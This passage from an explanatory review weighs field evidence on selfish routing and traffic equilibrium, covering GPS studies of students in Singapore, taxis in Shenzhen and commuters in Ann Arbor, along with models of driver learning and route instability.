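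In a follow-up study, Tang, Levinson and Cheng linked the use of slower routes to the length and directness of the trip, the number of turns and the driver's age. Their simplest explanation is that people care about more than average travel time.

### Singapore students and their neighbours

In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) compared travellers with their neighbours instead of with a calculated route. Students in Singapore carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The researchers analysed 15,875 students' morning trips from home to school.

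They grouped students who went to the same school, travelled the same way (by car or by public transport), lived within about 400 metres of one another and left within the same 20 minutes on the same day. Compared with the fastest student in their group, the others took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer and an average of about 6 minutes longer. The average trip took about 29 minutes.

This method misses any faster route that nobody in the group used. It also counts bad luck, such as a missed bus, as a bad choice. One of the study's checks suggests that luck matters a lot. In 230 groups, the same students appeared on at least two days, and in 113 of these, about half, the same student was fastest every time. Monnot and colleagues see this as a sign of consistency. But the groups averaged no more than about two and a half students, and if two students are equally fast, the same one will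 be faster on both of two days half the time by chance.

Average traffic can be at equilibrium even when many travellers lose this much time. Suppose the side road in the Bonn game has an average of six users, with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is close to what the participants produced. In a typical round, a little under half of the participants are on the slower road. Their trips take about 9 units longer than trips on the other road, a difference equal to 29 per cent of the average trip time. For the Singapore students, the difference is 21 per cent.

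The students changed routes much less often than laboratory players. Of those who used the same means of transport every day, 94 per cent also kept to the same route, whereas about a quarter of the Bonn participants changed road in each round. The comparison is loose, because half of these students used public transport, where there may be only one sensible route, and those who came by car may not have chosen the route themselves.

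### How inefficient was the traffic in Singapore?

Monnot and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the travel time added by selfish routing, because an exact figure would have required knowing the system optimum for the whole city. They divided the students' recorded travel times by Google's estimates for light traffic, since no arrangement of traffic can make a trip faster than it would be on empty roads. The students' total travel time was therefore at most 1.34 times the optimum.

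Monnot and colleagues contrast this with 2.15, the worst possible ratio for a travel-time formula that road engineers often use. But the overall figure is low mainly because it includes public transport, where the ratio was 1.18. For cars alone it was 1.86, so the data do not even rule out a gap of one third, the maximum for linear travel times.

The true inefficiency could also be far below the limit. On Ezaki and colleagues' two identical roads, 20 travellers take 60 minutes each at equilibrium, which is also the optimum, so selfish routing adds no delay. Because a lone traveller would take 24 minutes, the same calculation still gives a ratio of 2.5.

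Congestion may not be the only reason for the high figure for cars. In an earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), car trips took 1.4 times as long as Google's estimates for heavy traffic. Detours, stops or errors in detecting when a trip began and ended could have contributed.

### Selfish and cooperative routes in Shenzhen

Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, tested the user equilibrium against the system optimum using about 190,000 taxi trips with passengers in Shenzhen, China. For each trip they calculated three routes: the fastest on empty roads, the fastest in actual traffic, and the one that would add least to everyone's total travel time. They compared these with the routes the taxis took and with the number of taxis that passed through each junction.

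| Assumed route | Trips matched to within 10% | Variation between junctions explained | Average error per junction, taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest on empty roads | 37.6% | 75% | 27 |
| Fastest in actual traffic (user equilibrium) | 38.2% | 89% | 19 |
| Least added time for everyone (system optimum) | 26.3% | 60% | 41 |

The user equilibrium failed to predict most individual routes, but it predicted traffic at the junctions well, explaining 89 per cent of the variation. Some of that success comes from knowing where each trip started and ended, since routes predicted for empty roads already explained 75 per cent. The increase from 75 to 89 per cent is better evidence that drivers take congestion into account.

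The method exaggerates how far traffic was from the system optimum. Suppose six of the ten drivers in the opening example take the variable road, one more than is best for the group. Each of them then adds about 12 minutes to the group's total, compared with 10 for each driver on the fixed road. The method would therefore assign all ten drivers to the fixed road and produce a very poor match, although only one driver is on the wrong road. It also exaggerates small departures from the user equilibrium, so comparing the two results is fairer than considering either alone.

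The drivers were also professionals, whose fares may have influenced their routes. And 19.3 per cent of the trips matched all three predictions, so those trips provide no evidence about motive.

### When individual errors cancel out

Traffic on each road can be close to equilibrium even if many drivers choose badly, as long as others compensate. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and the equilibrium puts 700 on the first and 300 on the second. If 100 drivers toss a coin, about 50 of them take each road, and the other 900 can restore the equilibrium by splitting 650 to 250. Even if 600 drivers tossed coins, the other 400 could restore it by all taking the first road.

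Players in the 18-player Braess game cannot offset each other's mistakes this way, because the equilibrium puts everyone on the link. If two players take an old route by mistake, the other 16 are already on the link and cannot move there to replace them.

Errors also don't cancel out when many drivers make the same one. Suppose the trip on each of two identical roads takes one minute longer for every 100 drivers using it, and each minute of difference between the roads makes 50 drivers switch to the faster one the next day. If one road has 100 drivers too many and the other 100 too few, the difference is 2 minutes, so 100 drivers switch and traffic is balanced.

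If the roads are narrower and every 100 users add 2.5 minutes to the trip, the same imbalance makes a 5-minute difference in travel time. Then 250 drivers switch, and the other road has 150 too many. The next day 375 switch back, which leaves the first road with 225 too many. The drivers overreact more each day, although the same drivers would settle at once on wide roads.

*The route to chaos in routing games* proves a similar result for a model of learning drivers. In every network in the basic class it studies, traffic becomes unstable above some level of demand. The traffic on each route, averaged over time, still converges exactly to its equilibrium level. But when the equilibrium splits drivers evenly between two roads, the average travel time approaches its worst possible value as the number of drivers grows, because nearly everyone crowds onto one road and then the other.

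If traffic swings from day to day, its average can match the equilibrium forecast perfectly even though travel times are far worse than predicted. The Shenzhen data cover a single day, so they cannot rule out such swings.

### What newer tracking data add

Wu and colleagues also applied their learning model, which fitted some laboratory data well, to vehicles tracked in Ann Arbor, Michigan, over 66 weekdays in spring 2022. On one of the three journeys they studied, the highway took 11.0 minutes on average and the local route 11.9, and about two thirds of trips used the highway.

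According to the model, these commuters seem to have learned very slowly, giving the latest day's travel times a weight of only 2.4 per cent. At that rate, an initial impression would take about 29 days to lose half its influence. By the model's estimates, commuters also had a more than 60 per cent chance of not travelling on a given weekday, whereas laboratory players travel in every round.

These estimates depend on little data. An average of only three trips a day were recorded between the hospital area and the highway interchange. Wu and colleagues also had to assume a fixed pool of ten commuters, and this assumption largely determines how often people appear to stay at home. Their simulations also show that different learning rules can produce similar traffic.

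Larger samples of trips do not show why drivers chose their routes. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, used 131,792 trips in Seoul. Their model assumes that every driver takes the route with the lowest perceived cost, and it estimates those costs. It can help predict routes, but it can't test whether drivers are selfish, because almost any route is the best one for some set of perceived costs, including a route chosen to spare others a delay.

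Travellers consider more than time when choosing a route. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025), which tracked rail passengers in Tokyo by smartphone, found that distance and the number of transfers also influenced their choices.

A driver who takes a road that is three minutes slower may have misjudged the times, stopped comparing routes, come to like the road, or decided to leave the faster one to others. The GPS record is the same in all four cases. An experimenter can tell these reasons apart by changing one thing at a time. Telling drivers the true travel times should correct a mistake, and changing how many other people a choice delays should affect only considerate drivers. This is harder on real roads, where traffic, habits and information often change together.

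### Is transfer still unproven?

Mahmassani and Jou (2000), in *Transferring insights into commuter behavior dynamics from laboratory experiments to field surveys*, wrote that the relevance of laboratory findings to real traffic "has not been sufficiently established". In what they called an informal test, they compared field surveys with experiments in which real commuters drove in simulated traffic. Twenty years later, *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* raised the same doubt and simulated a Braess network in which individual cars block one another. The paradox appeared both when the simulated drivers relied on their own experience and when they received predictions like those of a navigation app. This partly answers the objection that laboratory traffic is too simple, but the drivers followed rules the researchers had written.

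The most convincing way to find out whether the laboratory results carry over is to test each one separately in controlled experiments on real roads. Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues (2017) point out that smartphones and connected vehicles make large field experiments with payments cheaper, and that virtual reality can make laboratory driving more realistic. Evidence from Shenzhen already gives some support to the Bonn finding that totals are predictable even though individual choices are not. The Singapore students kept to steady routes, which suggests that laboratory players switch more often than real travellers do. Laboratory results on selfishness are harder to apply to real drivers, because the payments reward people only for their own travel time.

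One such field experiment has already taken place in Denmark, where an app recorded drivers' routes during a test of road pricing in 2024 and 2025. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) uses only the trips from the control periods to estimate how much drivers value their time. Comparing those trips with the routes the same drivers took when they had to pay would show whether charges change routes on real roads as they did in Hartman's bridge game.
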